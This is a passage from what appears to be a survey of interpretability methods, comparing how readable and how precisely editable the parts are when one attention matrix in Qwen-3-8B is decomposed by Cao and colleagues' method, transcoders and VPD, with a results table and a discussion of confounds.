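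Direct comparisons are rare, perhaps because the two fields have little contact. Tarasov and colleagues say that no existing interpretability survey covers recent work analysing multilinear structure. Cao and colleagues made the closest comparison on one attention matrix, applying several methods to the output matrix of layer 17 in Qwen-3-8B. Each method had 36,864 parts, with 32 active per token on average. For the readability score, a language model was given four texts that activate a part and one that does not, and had to pick the odd one out, so guessing gives 0.20. The last column shows how precisely deleting parts from the weights affected a chosen feature, relative to deleting random parts.

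| Method | Readability | Overlap between parts | Precision of edits relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues' method | 0.57 | 0.03 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder | 0.60 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

VPD did no better than chance here, although its parts were about as readable as transcoder features in the small model for which its designers tuned it. This is possibly because VPD is trained on the predictions of the whole model, which a single matrix in a deep model barely affects. But when Cao and colleagues gave VPD their own training signal at the matrix's output, its readability rose only to 0.24, so most of the gap must have another cause. Their tests of edits used SAE features as targets, which favours methods that learn from such features. The advantage of 6.7 over 2.5 comes mostly from differences in the random baselines by which the scores were divided. Before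 that division, the two methods were almost equally precise, at 0.053 and 0.050.

Cao and colleagues' test did not include singular vectors, a Tucker decomposition or an MPO. The only comparison for singular vectors is the indirect one with SAE features in GPT-2 small, which uses scores from separate studies. The SVD would be easy to add to the test because it needs no training and would add at most 4,096 parts to score.
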